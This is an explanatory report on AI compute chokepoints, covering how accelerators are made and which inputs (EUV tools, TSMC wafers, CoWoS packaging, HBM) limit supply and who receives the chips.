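# Compute chokepoints in AI: who makes the chips, who gets them, and what control over them allows

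## What is a compute chokepoint, and how is an AI chip made?

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to build and run AI systems. For large models, nearly all of it comes from accelerators, processors built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium.

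Developers use accelerators for training and inference. To train a model, the chips run huge quantities of text, images or other data through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. In inference, the chips run the finished model to answer requests, with the weights fixed. Both take many chips. An accelerator that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, while 50,000 in parallel would finish in a little over three weeks. A single answer takes far less arithmetic, but a large model's weights may not fit on one chip, the chips must read the weights from memory repeatedly as they generate the answer, and millions of people may be asking at once.

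Both kinds of demand keep rising. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, cites an estimate that training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the deep-learning era. Developers also pay for training before they know what a model will earn (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*), and they keep spending afterwards on retraining, evaluation and deployment.

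AI chips reach data centres through a long supply chain, and some of its steps have very few suppliers. A step is a chokepoint when so few firms or countries control it that they can restrict everyone downstream, meaning everyone closer to the final user. Four tests identify a chokepoint: few suppliers perform the step, buyers have no close substitute, a new supplier would need years to enter, and outsiders can observe the goods that pass through it.

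A large market share alone does not create a chokepoint. Japan had 88% of the market for wafer handlers in data from around 2021, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, but these machines are relatively simple, and firms in the US, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China make them too. New competitors can also enter a market quickly. Chinese firms' share of the market for wafer-polishing tools rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

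Observability matters mainly to governments, which struggle to enforce a ban on goods they cannot track. Akimitsu draws here on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argued in 2019 that jurisdiction over the hub of an economic network lets a state shut others out and watch what passes through.

A chokepoint can do damage by raising prices or by cutting off supply. Akimitsu separates the two with a standard result. When an input's price rises by 1%, the cost of the finished product rises by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. An input that makes up a hundredth of the cost can double in price and add only 1%. Gallium, a metal that chipmakers use in tiny amounts and that China refines almost alone, is such an input, so the danger is not getting it at all. The argument fits memory less well. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures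 from the market researcher Counterpoint, says that revenue from DRAM, the working memory of computers, was almost five times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, chiefly because prices rose.

### From blueprint to data centre

An accelerator begins as a design file. Engineers at Nvidia, Google or AMD describe what the circuits should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors, checks it for errors and simulates its behaviour. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market for this software, and Akimitsu puts the top three firms' share at 74%. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry. In Lin's older data, American firms have 52% of that market and Arm, a British company under Japanese ownership, has 43%. A new EDA vendor would have to match its tools to each manufacturer's process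 and persuade customers to risk years of work on them.

Customers take two to three years to design a complex chip for a new process and another one or two to qualify it and increase production, according to C.C. Wei, chairman of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, quoted in 3DTested's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*.

Most chip designers don't own a factory. They send the layout to a foundry, a company that runs chip factories (fabs) to make other firms' designs. The raw material is a wafer, a thin disc that a supplier slices from a silicon crystal. In the fab, the wafer goes through a repeating sequence of machines many times. Deposition tools coat it with an ultra-thin layer of material, lithography tools print a pattern in a light-sensitive film, etching tools engrave that pattern into the layer below, and cleaning tools strip off the remaining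 film. Polishing tools also flatten the surface dozens of times.

Each kind of tool has its own small group of makers. According to CSET, American firms held 61% of the market for deposition tools in 2024, 59% for dry etching and 60% for polishing, while Dutch firms held 79% of the lithography market and Japanese firms 17%. The industry calls each generation of the manufacturing process a node. Recent nodes are 5nm, 3nm and now 2nm, with smaller numbers indicating denser transistors.

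A fab needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, to print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. Inside the machine, laser pulses hit tiny droplets of molten tin and turn them into plasma that emits EUV light. ASML says its latest commercial sources repeat this 60,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors instead of lenses. Winston, in the newsletter *Frontier*, counts about eleven reflections, each returning at most 70% of the light that arrives, so at most about 2% (0.7¹¹) reaches the wafer.

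The mirrors come from the German firm Zeiss. According to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market researcher, the optical system has more than 35,000 parts, and its mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre. The newest version of the machine, High-NA, costs over $350 million.

A rival with a complete set of drawings would still be far from a working machine, because it would have to recreate the skills of ASML and its suppliers. ASML had 5,100 suppliers and spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. One of those suppliers, Carl Zeiss SMT, is the only source of ASML's optics, as longform.social emphasizes in its reading of the report. The rival would also have to keep up with ASML's improvements. The main EUV model ASML sold in 2025 processes 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for its predecessor, according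 to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*.

A competitive foundry needs more than the machines. The hardest thing to buy is yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, because engineers raise it by running a process, finding what went wrong and adjusting hundreds of steps. Samsung, the second-largest foundry, has EUV machines and a 2nm process, but in mid-2026 its main aim was still to improve that process's yield, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*. A new fab also takes two to three years to build and one to two more to bring up to volume, Wei said in April 2026 when asked about Elon Musk's plan for a fab called Terafab, according to TrendForce's *TSMC on Terafab* (2026).

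A finished wafer carries perhaps a hundred AI chips. Test equipment probes each one electrically, and a saw cuts the wafer into dies, each containing the silicon for one chip. The manufacturer discards the dies that fail, except for some that it sells with the faulty parts switched off.

A processor die alone is of little use, because it can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. Manufacturers solve this with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM dies placed right beside the processor. A base die at the bottom of the stack connects the memory to the GPU. Only SK hynix and Samsung, both of South Korea, and Micron of the US supply HBM in quantity. The newest generation in volume production is HBM4. According to the Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, Samsung makes its HBM4 base die in its own 4nm foundry process and risked lower yields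 by moving to a newer DRAM process at the same time.

Even experienced HBM makers can face delays. SK hynix had led the market for years when trouble synchronising HBM4's data signals delayed its mass production until the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). A newcomer would first need a memory fab, and would then face the same customer tests without that experience.

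Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and HBM stacks. In TSMC's method, CoWoS, they sit side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring, which sits on a larger base called the substrate. A mistake at this stage wastes a good processor and several good memory stacks, so customers are slow to trust an unproven packager. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share at about 90%. Intel offers a rival method, EMIB. The substrate could also be a bottleneck. Large AI packages use ABF substrates, named after an insulating film, and SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook* (2026) describes these substrates as an additional constraint on packaging.

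Assemblers such as Foxconn and Quanta then mount the packaged accelerators on boards with general-purpose processors (CPUs), ordinary memory, networking and cooling, and fit the boards into racks for the data centre. Several contract manufacturers compete for this work, so it is unlikely to be a chokepoint. But Counterpoint's figures in the 凤凰网 report show cloud AI systems moving from four GPUs per CPU to two, so a shortage of ordinary memory can now also delay an AI server.

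### How concentrated is each step?

Economists put supplier counts on a common scale with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Here each s is one firm's share in per cent. A monopoly has an index of 100², or 10,000. A firm with 90% of a market contributes 90², or 8,100. The remaining 10% adds 100 points if a single rival holds it, and one point if it is split evenly among a hundred rivals. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which for 8,100 is about 1.2. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

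Akimitsu applies the index to the whole chain, with values as of July 2026. The use of AI models scores only about 1,150, while gallium production scores 9,804. The chip and compute steps fall between these two scores, except for EUV lithography, which has the maximum score. The last column of the table adds more recent figures from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

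| Step | Leading share (Akimitsu) | HHI (Akimitsu) | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | |
| Design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | |
| HBM | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% in Q2 2026 (Counterpoint Research); HHI about 3,900 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | |
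| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | not given | |
| Wafer-fab equipment | 70% (five firms) | not given | |
| Silicon wafers | 90% (five firms) | not given | |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | not given | TSMC 72.5% of all foundry revenue in Q2 2026 (TrendForce); HHI about 5,350 |

The note under Akimitsu's table labels all of these as 2025 market figures. That cannot be right for EUV lithography and leading-edge fabrication, since both rows cite a 2021 report by Saif Khan, Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson. Its information was generally current as of 2019, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Advanced Semiconductor Supply Chain Dataset*, which took most of its data from the report. The age of the data doesn't matter for ASML, because it is still the only seller of EUV machines.

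Taiwan's 92% share is best treated as a historical figure, because Samsung and Intel both had 2nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). The newer figures are not directly comparable, since they include older nodes as well as the leading edge. TrendForce gives TSMC 72.5% of the foundry market, and Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, gives Taiwan as a whole more than 78%, though Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in a high number. Taiwan's share at the newest nodes is very likely higher than both figures.

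The HBM row is out of date for the opposite reason, which is that the market changes quickly. Akimitsu's figure of 4,174 exactly matches the result from Counterpoint's market shares for the last quarter of 2025 (57%, 22% and 21%). Half a year later, Samsung had gained eleven percentage points. The bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter of 2026, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). The lead is now contestable, but only the same three firms are competing for it.

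### Substitutes, entry and visibility

The index covers only the number and size of suppliers. On the other tests the companies differ a good deal.

ASML passes all of these tests. The nearest substitute for EUV is the older deep-ultraviolet immersion scanner, which the Chinese foundry SMIC reportedly used to make 7nm chips, but ASML has about nine-tenths of that market too, according to Lin's data. EUV scanners are also easy to monitor, since each is roughly the size of a bus and Winston puts 2025 deliveries at 48.

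TSMC's case is nearly as strong, though it has competitors in Samsung and Intel. TSMC is protected by the time a customer needs to switch foundries. By Wei's figures, a designer that chose another foundry today would wait three to five years for chips in volume. Wei has an interest in saying so, but Samsung's slow progress on 2nm yields also suggests that switching is slow. Outsiders can follow TSMC's business closely because companies listed in Taiwan publish their revenue every month.

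HBM buyers can make three suppliers compete, but only up to a point. I-Connect007's *HBM4 Validation Expected in 2Q26* reports TrendForce's view that no single supplier could meet the needs of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. Two of the suppliers are Korean and one is American, so either country would need the other's help to cut a buyer off completely. Entry into the market is slow, and Counterpoint expects most major new memory fabs to start production only in 2028. Analysts can also learn a surprising amount about HBM flows from customs data, without the companies' help. Bernstein based its HBM revenue estimates on Korean export statistics by province, since Samsung packages its HBM in one province and SK hynix produces in two others. Such estimates can be wrong in detail.

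Design software is the weakest of the five chokepoints. Its concentration by firm is 2,030, barely above the antitrust threshold, although the United States held 96% of it in Lin's older data. Software and circuit designs are harder to track than physical equipment and, as Lin notes, easier to transfer and use. Despite the American lead, China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries have won a share of chip design.

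Nvidia is the most debatable chokepoint. Akimitsu's figure of 86% for its market share would by itself give a concentration index of about 7,400, but that figure rests on analysts' estimates, and Google, Amazon and AMD offer substitutes. Customers stay with Nvidia partly because of CUDA, the software platform for programming its chips. A new rival needs several years to produce its first design and must then queue for the same foundry, memory and packaging that Nvidia uses. Accelerators are hard to track after they are sold because they are small and easy to resell. Researchers at CSET who compared ways of checking where AI chips have ended up favoured a system that estimates a chip's location from its responses to network signals, supplemented by a small number of physical inspections.

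## What limits how many AI chips can be made?

An accelerator needs processor dies, HBM and advanced packaging in fixed proportions, and extra supplies of one can't make up for a lack of another. Suppose there are enough dies for a million accelerators, enough memory for 800,000 and enough packaging for 600,000. Manufacturers can then finish only 600,000:

output = the smallest of (logic limit, memory limit, packaging limit)

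Making more dies would not increase output, but more packaging would raise it to 800,000, at which point memory would become the limit. The limiting input may therefore change from one year to the next.

### Which input was scarcest in 2025?

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, estimated how much of the world's 2025 supply of each input went into accelerators designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. The companies don't publish these figures, so Epoch AI derived them from chip sales, which it inferred mainly by dividing revenue by estimated prices.

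A chip uses up its inputs well before its sale. Epoch AI dated the logic dies to about 16 weeks before shipment, and the packaging and memory to about eight weeks before. It also added chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. Then it converted the chips into inputs, using formulas that Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

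CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three because a failed package wastes everything in it. CoWoS capacity is measured in wafers because TSMC builds many packages on one wafer and then cuts them apart.

Epoch AI also estimated the total supply of each input. For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from 3nm and 5nm wafers by estimated wafer prices (about $20,000 for 3nm) and scaled the result up, assuming that TSMC makes 90% of the world's advanced wafers. For HBM, it used Micron's estimates of the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For CoWoS, it interpolated linearly between analysts' year-end estimates.

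Most of these inputs are ranges, so Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value from each range and calculates the shares. The simulation repeats this 10,000 times, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results give the margin of error.

The four designers used over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. Its quarterly dataset, which uses different time lags, gives similar shares of 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic.

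The percentages measure different things. The CoWoS figure is a share of capacity, so a value near 90% means that the lines were almost full. The HBM figure is a share of sales, and it would be high even without a shortage because few buyers want HBM for anything but accelerators. SK hynix and Micron had sold out for the year, which is better evidence of a memory shortage. AI chips used a low share of TSMC's logic wafers, but phone and PC chips used most of the rest, so AI designers could get more only if TSMC made more wafers or moved some from other customers.

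The quarterly figures suggest that the tightest input changed from CoWoS to HBM during 2025. The four designers took 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then 83–86% for the rest of the year as TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM rose from 64–68% in 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025, partly because Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, while the older H100 has 80. Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones, which depend heavily on the assumed lags and on when companies built up their stocks.

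The annual figures have weaknesses too. TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity, and chip designers don't disclose yields or packages per wafer, so these have to be estimated, and any error affects the shares. Epoch AI also had to guess what Nvidia's and AMD's inventories contain. It left out inventories held for Google and Amazon, which probably makes their shares too low.

Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's results. JP Morgan put AMD's use of CoWoS in 2025 at 52,000 wafers, close to Epoch AI's 55,000. For Google, JP Morgan's figure is 96,000 and Epoch AI's is 81,000, but JP Morgan's covers all the chips that Google's partner Broadcom handles. The checks are not fully independent, because the trade site SemiWiki supplied some of the capacity estimates and some of the market shares that Epoch AI compared its results with. Still, the logic estimate would have to be wrong by a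 factor of seven or more to match the other two, and nothing in the comparisons suggests an error that large.

### How many accelerators does a packaging line produce?

The CoWoS formula also works in the other direction:

accelerators per month = CoWoS wafers per month × packages per wafer × packaging yield

At the end of 2025, TSMC could process about 70,000 CoWoS wafers a month. Epoch AI puts the yield of the mature version of CoWoS at 95–99%, so 97% is a fair middle value. The number of packages per wafer depends on the chip. Epoch AI's figures for Amazon's Trainium2 imply about 25, since roughly 1.2 million of the chips went through packaging in 2025 and used some 47,000 wafers. If every line made packages of that size, the result would be

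70,000 × 25 × 0.97 ≈ 1.7 million accelerators a month.

Actual output was lower because many accelerators have larger packages. If each package took up twice the area, only 12 would fit on a wafer, and the total would fall to about 810,000. Better yield couldn't make up for that, since even a 100% yield would add only 3%. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) already reports a yield above the value used here.

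Now suppose that HBM runs short first. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM market was worth $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about $3.7 billion a month. At $15 a gigabyte, an assumed round price, that buys about 250 million gigabytes. If each accelerator carries 192 gigabytes, like Nvidia's B200, memory allows

250 million ÷ 192 × 0.97 ≈ 1.26 million accelerators a month.

A quarter of the packaging capacity in the first calculation would then go unused. With 288 gigabytes per chip, the limit would fall to about 840,000 chips, and half the capacity would go unused. A higher price per gigabyte would lower both limits, because the same revenue would mean less memory.

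### How fast has CoWoS capacity grown?

TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so the only figures come from analysts and equipment makers. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, published by the Taiwanese trade newspaper Digitimes, attributes the 200K figure to "market chatter". 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), which summarizes Digitimes reporting in Chinese, adds a figure for 2026 from equipment makers. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) relays a separate Taiwanese report with a forecast extending to 2028.

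| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Analysts, collected by Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Analysts, collected by Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Analysts, collected by Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 (older estimate) | Analysts, collected by Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | over 130,000 (newer estimate) | Unnamed equipment makers, via 东方财富网 |
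| 2027 | about 200,000; optimists expect 240,000–260,000 by year-end | Unnamed equipment makers and market talk, via 东方财富网 |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Taiwanese press report, via AsiaAI.FYI |

The best current estimates are about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and about 200,000 in 2027. The 2026 figure is firmer, because the equipment for it should already be in place or on order. The equipment makers describe 200,000 as a low target, but they would sell more equipment if the target were higher.

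Year-end capacity overstates what the lines process over the year. If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers per month during 2026, the lines process about 1.2 million wafers that year, nearly twice the 2025 total.

The number of accelerators will probably grow more slowly than the number of wafers, because packages are getting larger. The industry measures package size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. In October 2026 TSMC said it was mass-producing five-reticle packages and developing nine- and fourteen-reticle versions, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report with a transcript of the company's earnings call. A larger package usually holds more computing power, so total computing capacity can still rise quickly while the number of accelerators rises slowly.

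### Did the bottleneck move in 2026?

Logic wafers were already scarcer than Epoch AI's 12% figure might suggest. In October 2025 TSMC's management said capacity for AI chips was tight in both wafer production and packaging, according to a summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. In January 2026 management called TSMC's own wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI, according to a summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

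By the summer, TSMC was reporting shortages of both packaging and advanced wafers. On its July earnings call, its chairman, C.C. Wei, said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). A Deutsche Bank analyst on the call suggested that demand for wafers at 3nm and below was 30–50% above supply and asked whether the real gap was larger. Wei declined to give a number but called it "a very big gap". In September, supply chain sources also described 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS capacity as short (Chen, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, 2026).

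TSMC's investments are better evidence of a shortage than its statements, because a company gains from telling investors that it can't keep up with demand. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target, but it has three additional 3nm fabs under way and announced a fourth in October, according to 张. It is also converting 5nm tools to 3nm work and expects to more than double its 2nm capacity in 2027. TSMC probably wouldn't spend so much on 3nm, an older node, if it had wafers to spare.

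TSMC's response to Intel suggests that packaging is also still a limit. When analysts asked in July whether Intel's rival packaging method, EMIB-T, was a threat, Wei welcomed it because TSMC could sell more wafers if customers had somewhere else to package them. That makes sense only if some customers run out of packaging before they run out of dies.

So logic wafers became a bottleneck alongside packaging. One cause is that newer accelerators, such as Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350, have moved from 5nm to 3nm. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced about 1.4 million 3nm wafers in 2025, compared with 2.4 million at 5nm, so accelerators could use a small share of the combined total but a large share of the 3nm supply. Another cause is AI agents, which use many CPUs alongside accelerators. According to TSMC, almost all CPU designers are its customers, and it has to balance wafers between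 CPUs and accelerators.

In October, Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

### The memory shortage reaches other buyers

HBM sales have kept growing in 2026. Bernstein puts Samsung and SK hynix's combined HBM sales for the third quarter at $16.3 billion, nearly 50% more than Epoch AI's figure for the whole market in the fourth quarter of 2025. Part of that increase may come from higher prices, so it doesn't show how many more accelerators the memory could supply.

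DRAM capacity used for HBM can't also make ordinary memory for PCs and phones. In June 2026 Wei expected PC makers to cope by using less memory and lowering their specifications (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). A month later TSMC said rising component prices were hurting consumer products and other price-sensitive markets. AI servers are also using more ordinary memory, so HBM is only part of the cause.

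The shortage has been very profitable for memory makers. On the July call, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin; TSMC's was 67.7%.

Memory prices affect chip designers' costs more than packaging prices do. Epoch AI estimates that the components in the four designers' chips cost $52.1 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for $31.5 billion of that, or 60%, and CoWoS packaging for 16%. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relays an unconfirmed TrendForce report that TSMC is considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%. On the 2025 figures, a 20% increase would add about 3% to component costs, while the same increase in HBM prices would add 12%.

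Shortages have also reached much older technology. Wei said in July that power-management chips, which fabs make on nodes as old as 90nm and 180nm, were scarce because AI data centres need so many of them. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reports that outside packaging firms and foundries that run older processes have started to raise prices.

### Why can't manufacturers simply build more?

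Chipmakers are building more fabs, but new capacity takes a long time to arrive. TSMC has nearly 20 plants under construction, and equipment makers say the crews work almost around the clock. The slowest part is building the fab, which needs a clean room, a large hall with filtered air and a steady temperature, before the tools can go in. The 3nm fab that TSMC announced in October 2026 should start volume production in the first half of 2028, according to 张. Volume production can still be months away once the building is ready for tools. TSMC was installing them in its second Arizona fab in October and expected volume production there in the third quarter of 2027.

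Packaging plants are quicker to equip, but their tools still take at least seven to nine months from order to production, according to 东方财富网. In July, equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to decide which of them would get its orders. They worried about missing delivery dates and having to undercut one another.

TSMC has given mixed accounts of how far equipment shortages limit its expansion. In June, Wei said that machines for making advanced chips were in short supply because toolmakers lacked components, Wang reported. Six weeks later, the finance chief told investors that TSMC expected no bottlenecks in its expansion plans because it orders far ahead. On the same call, Wei said that chip-testing machines were in short supply. By October, the finance chief also described the supply of equipment as tight.

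A new line also loses output while engineers learn to run it. Epoch AI reports that the version of CoWoS that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use started with lower yields, which improved after a change to one of the masks that carry the circuit pattern. A whole new node takes much longer, five to seven years from the start of development to high-volume production, according to Wei.

TSMC also has reasons to limit its expansion. It plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, up from the $52–56 billion it announced in January, although Wei attributed part of the increase to more expensive tools. Fabs that open in 2028 will need customers for years afterwards, and TSMC can't rely on the sum of its customers' forecasts. Wei said he believed each forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He didn't explain why, but if several cloud companies each expect to win the same business, their combined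 orders will exceed what the market can use. TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but he wouldn't rule out a dip before then.

This caution is reasonable for TSMC, but it prolongs the shortage. If TSMC builds too much, it bears the cost of the empty fabs itself, whereas if it builds too little, it loses some sales but customers with few alternatives mostly wait. Rivals reduce that imbalance by giving customers another supplier, and Wei said in October that TSMC didn't want to leave business to others.

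### Could electricity become the limit instead?

A power shortage limits how many chips data centres can switch on. Unlike a packaging shortage, it directly limits how many chips a fab produces only where the fab itself lacks electricity. If cloud companies can't get enough power, though, they will eventually order fewer accelerators.

TSMC's management played down this risk in January 2026, saying that its big cloud customers had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier, according to StatementDog. It said its first concern was Taiwan's own electricity supply. By October it had sent teams to check construction and power at data centres in the United States, and it called the results good, according to 张. TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors that its chips will be used, and its checks can't show whether every region will have enough power in 2028. But its customers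 were still raising their orders in October, which they would have little reason to do if they expected to lack the power to run the chips.

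## Who gets the chips, and on what terms?

Suppliers promised much of their output long ago, so a company that wants accelerators today can't get them just by outbidding everyone else. TSMC and the memory makers divide their capacity among chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD. The designers divide the finished accelerators among buyers, mostly cloud companies, and the cloud companies rent computing time to AI labs and other customers.

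### How do designers win capacity?

TSMC doesn't publish its allocations, but it checks customers' forecasts, which suggests that it values accurate ones. A designer with a record of accurate forecasts is less risky than a newcomer with a larger but doubtful order. High volume also helps, because engineers can raise yields faster when a line makes a lot of one product.

Designers can also back a forecast with a financial commitment. Under a long-term purchase commitment, the designer has to pay for agreed supplies even if its own sales fall short. A prepayment goes further by giving the supplier cash before production starts. Both shift risk away from the supplier and favour rich customers. Nvidia had $50.3 billion of supply commitments outstanding at the end of October 2025, according to its accounts. Digitimes reported in September 2026 that Micron saw the memory shortage pushing the market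 towards long-term deals and custom designs.

Supply chain sources told Chen in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced wafer and packaging capacity. Apple mostly needs wafers for phones and computers, while Nvidia needs both wafers and CoWoS packaging. Based on the estimates in the previous section, TSMC processed about 645,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025 if capacity grew steadily. Google's chips took roughly 13% of them, AMD's 9% and Amazon's Trainium2 7%. These three companies and Nvidia together took around 90%, which leaves about 60% for Nvidia.

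The smaller customers improved their position in 2026. According to Chen, Amazon sent TSMC more AI chip designs, and its chip unit, Annapurna, received more 3nm capacity. Chen also links the changes in allocation to Google's TPU and the Taiwanese designer MediaTek. AMD moved the compute dies of its newest accelerator, the MI455X, to 2nm while its rivals stayed on 3nm, so it depends less on the 3nm wafers they need. Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

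Nvidia could get a smaller share of capacity without getting fewer chips. If capacity grows from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month, Nvidia would receive fewer wafers than now only if its share fell from 60% to below 39%.

### How Nvidia got faster memory

A big enough customer can also change what its suppliers make. HBM4 follows a standard set by JEDEC, the industry body for memory, and each stack exchanges data with the processor over 2,048 connections. An accelerator's memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can move per second, is

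bandwidth = stacks × 2,048 × speed per connection ÷ 8

where dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. AMD's MI455X has 12 stacks running at 7.6 gigabits a second, which gives 23.3 terabytes a second. Nvidia's Rubin has only eight stacks. At the standard's 8 gigabits a second, it would reach 16.4 terabytes and fall well behind.

Nvidia asked the memory makers for about 10.7 gigabits a second instead, which brings Rubin to 22 terabytes a second. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), attributes the request directly to AMD's lead in bandwidth. The memory makers had to rework their HBM4, which delayed Rubin's production, but they had solved the problems by July 2026. Nvidia also has to use higher-quality memory than AMD, because fewer stacks can run at that speed.

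AMD, by contrast, dropped a plan to attach up to a terabyte of slower memory to each MI455X, in addition to the HBM. Shan and colleagues believe the memory shortage is the reason. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because they involve different kinds of memory. Still, three suppliers redesigned a product for Nvidia during a shortage, which they would be unlikely to have done for a small customer.

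### Which buyers do the designers serve?

Nvidia sells about half of its data-centre products to the largest cloud companies and Meta. In January 2025 the news site The Information reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion worth of racks with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These large buyers pay less per chip than the average customer, according to Epoch AI.

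Nvidia also has reasons to supply customers outside its five largest. Google and Amazon design competing accelerators, so Nvidia is safer selling to many buyers than to five. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, its sales to smaller customers grew faster than its sales to the top five. Google is still a large Nvidia customer, and one industry analyst has claimed that it buys so many GPUs because it can't get enough TPUs made.

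AMD has concentrated on a few very large customers. It signed deals with OpenAI in October 2025 and Meta in February 2026, and Anthropic has since announced that it will deploy two gigawatts of AMD's chips. (Companies now measure these orders by the electrical power the chips draw.) Microsoft is returning to AMD after skipping two generations of its chips. According to Shan and colleagues, Microsoft had left because an earlier AMD accelerator had unreliable Samsung memory and poor software.

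### Who owns the world's AI compute?

Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak 8-bit arithmetic rate.

Epoch AI gets these figures by estimating how many chips each designer has sold and assigning those chips to owners. It counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia publishes only its largest customers' combined share of sales. Epoch AI divides that share among them using analysts' estimates, including one from the research firm Omdia, and checks the result against each company's capital spending. Meta's spending, for instance, had grown too fast to fit a constant 11% share of Nvidia's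 sales, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%.

| Company | Nvidia chips bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 21% |
| Meta | 224,000 | about 13% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | about 9% |
| Google | 169,000 | about 9% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 7–8% |

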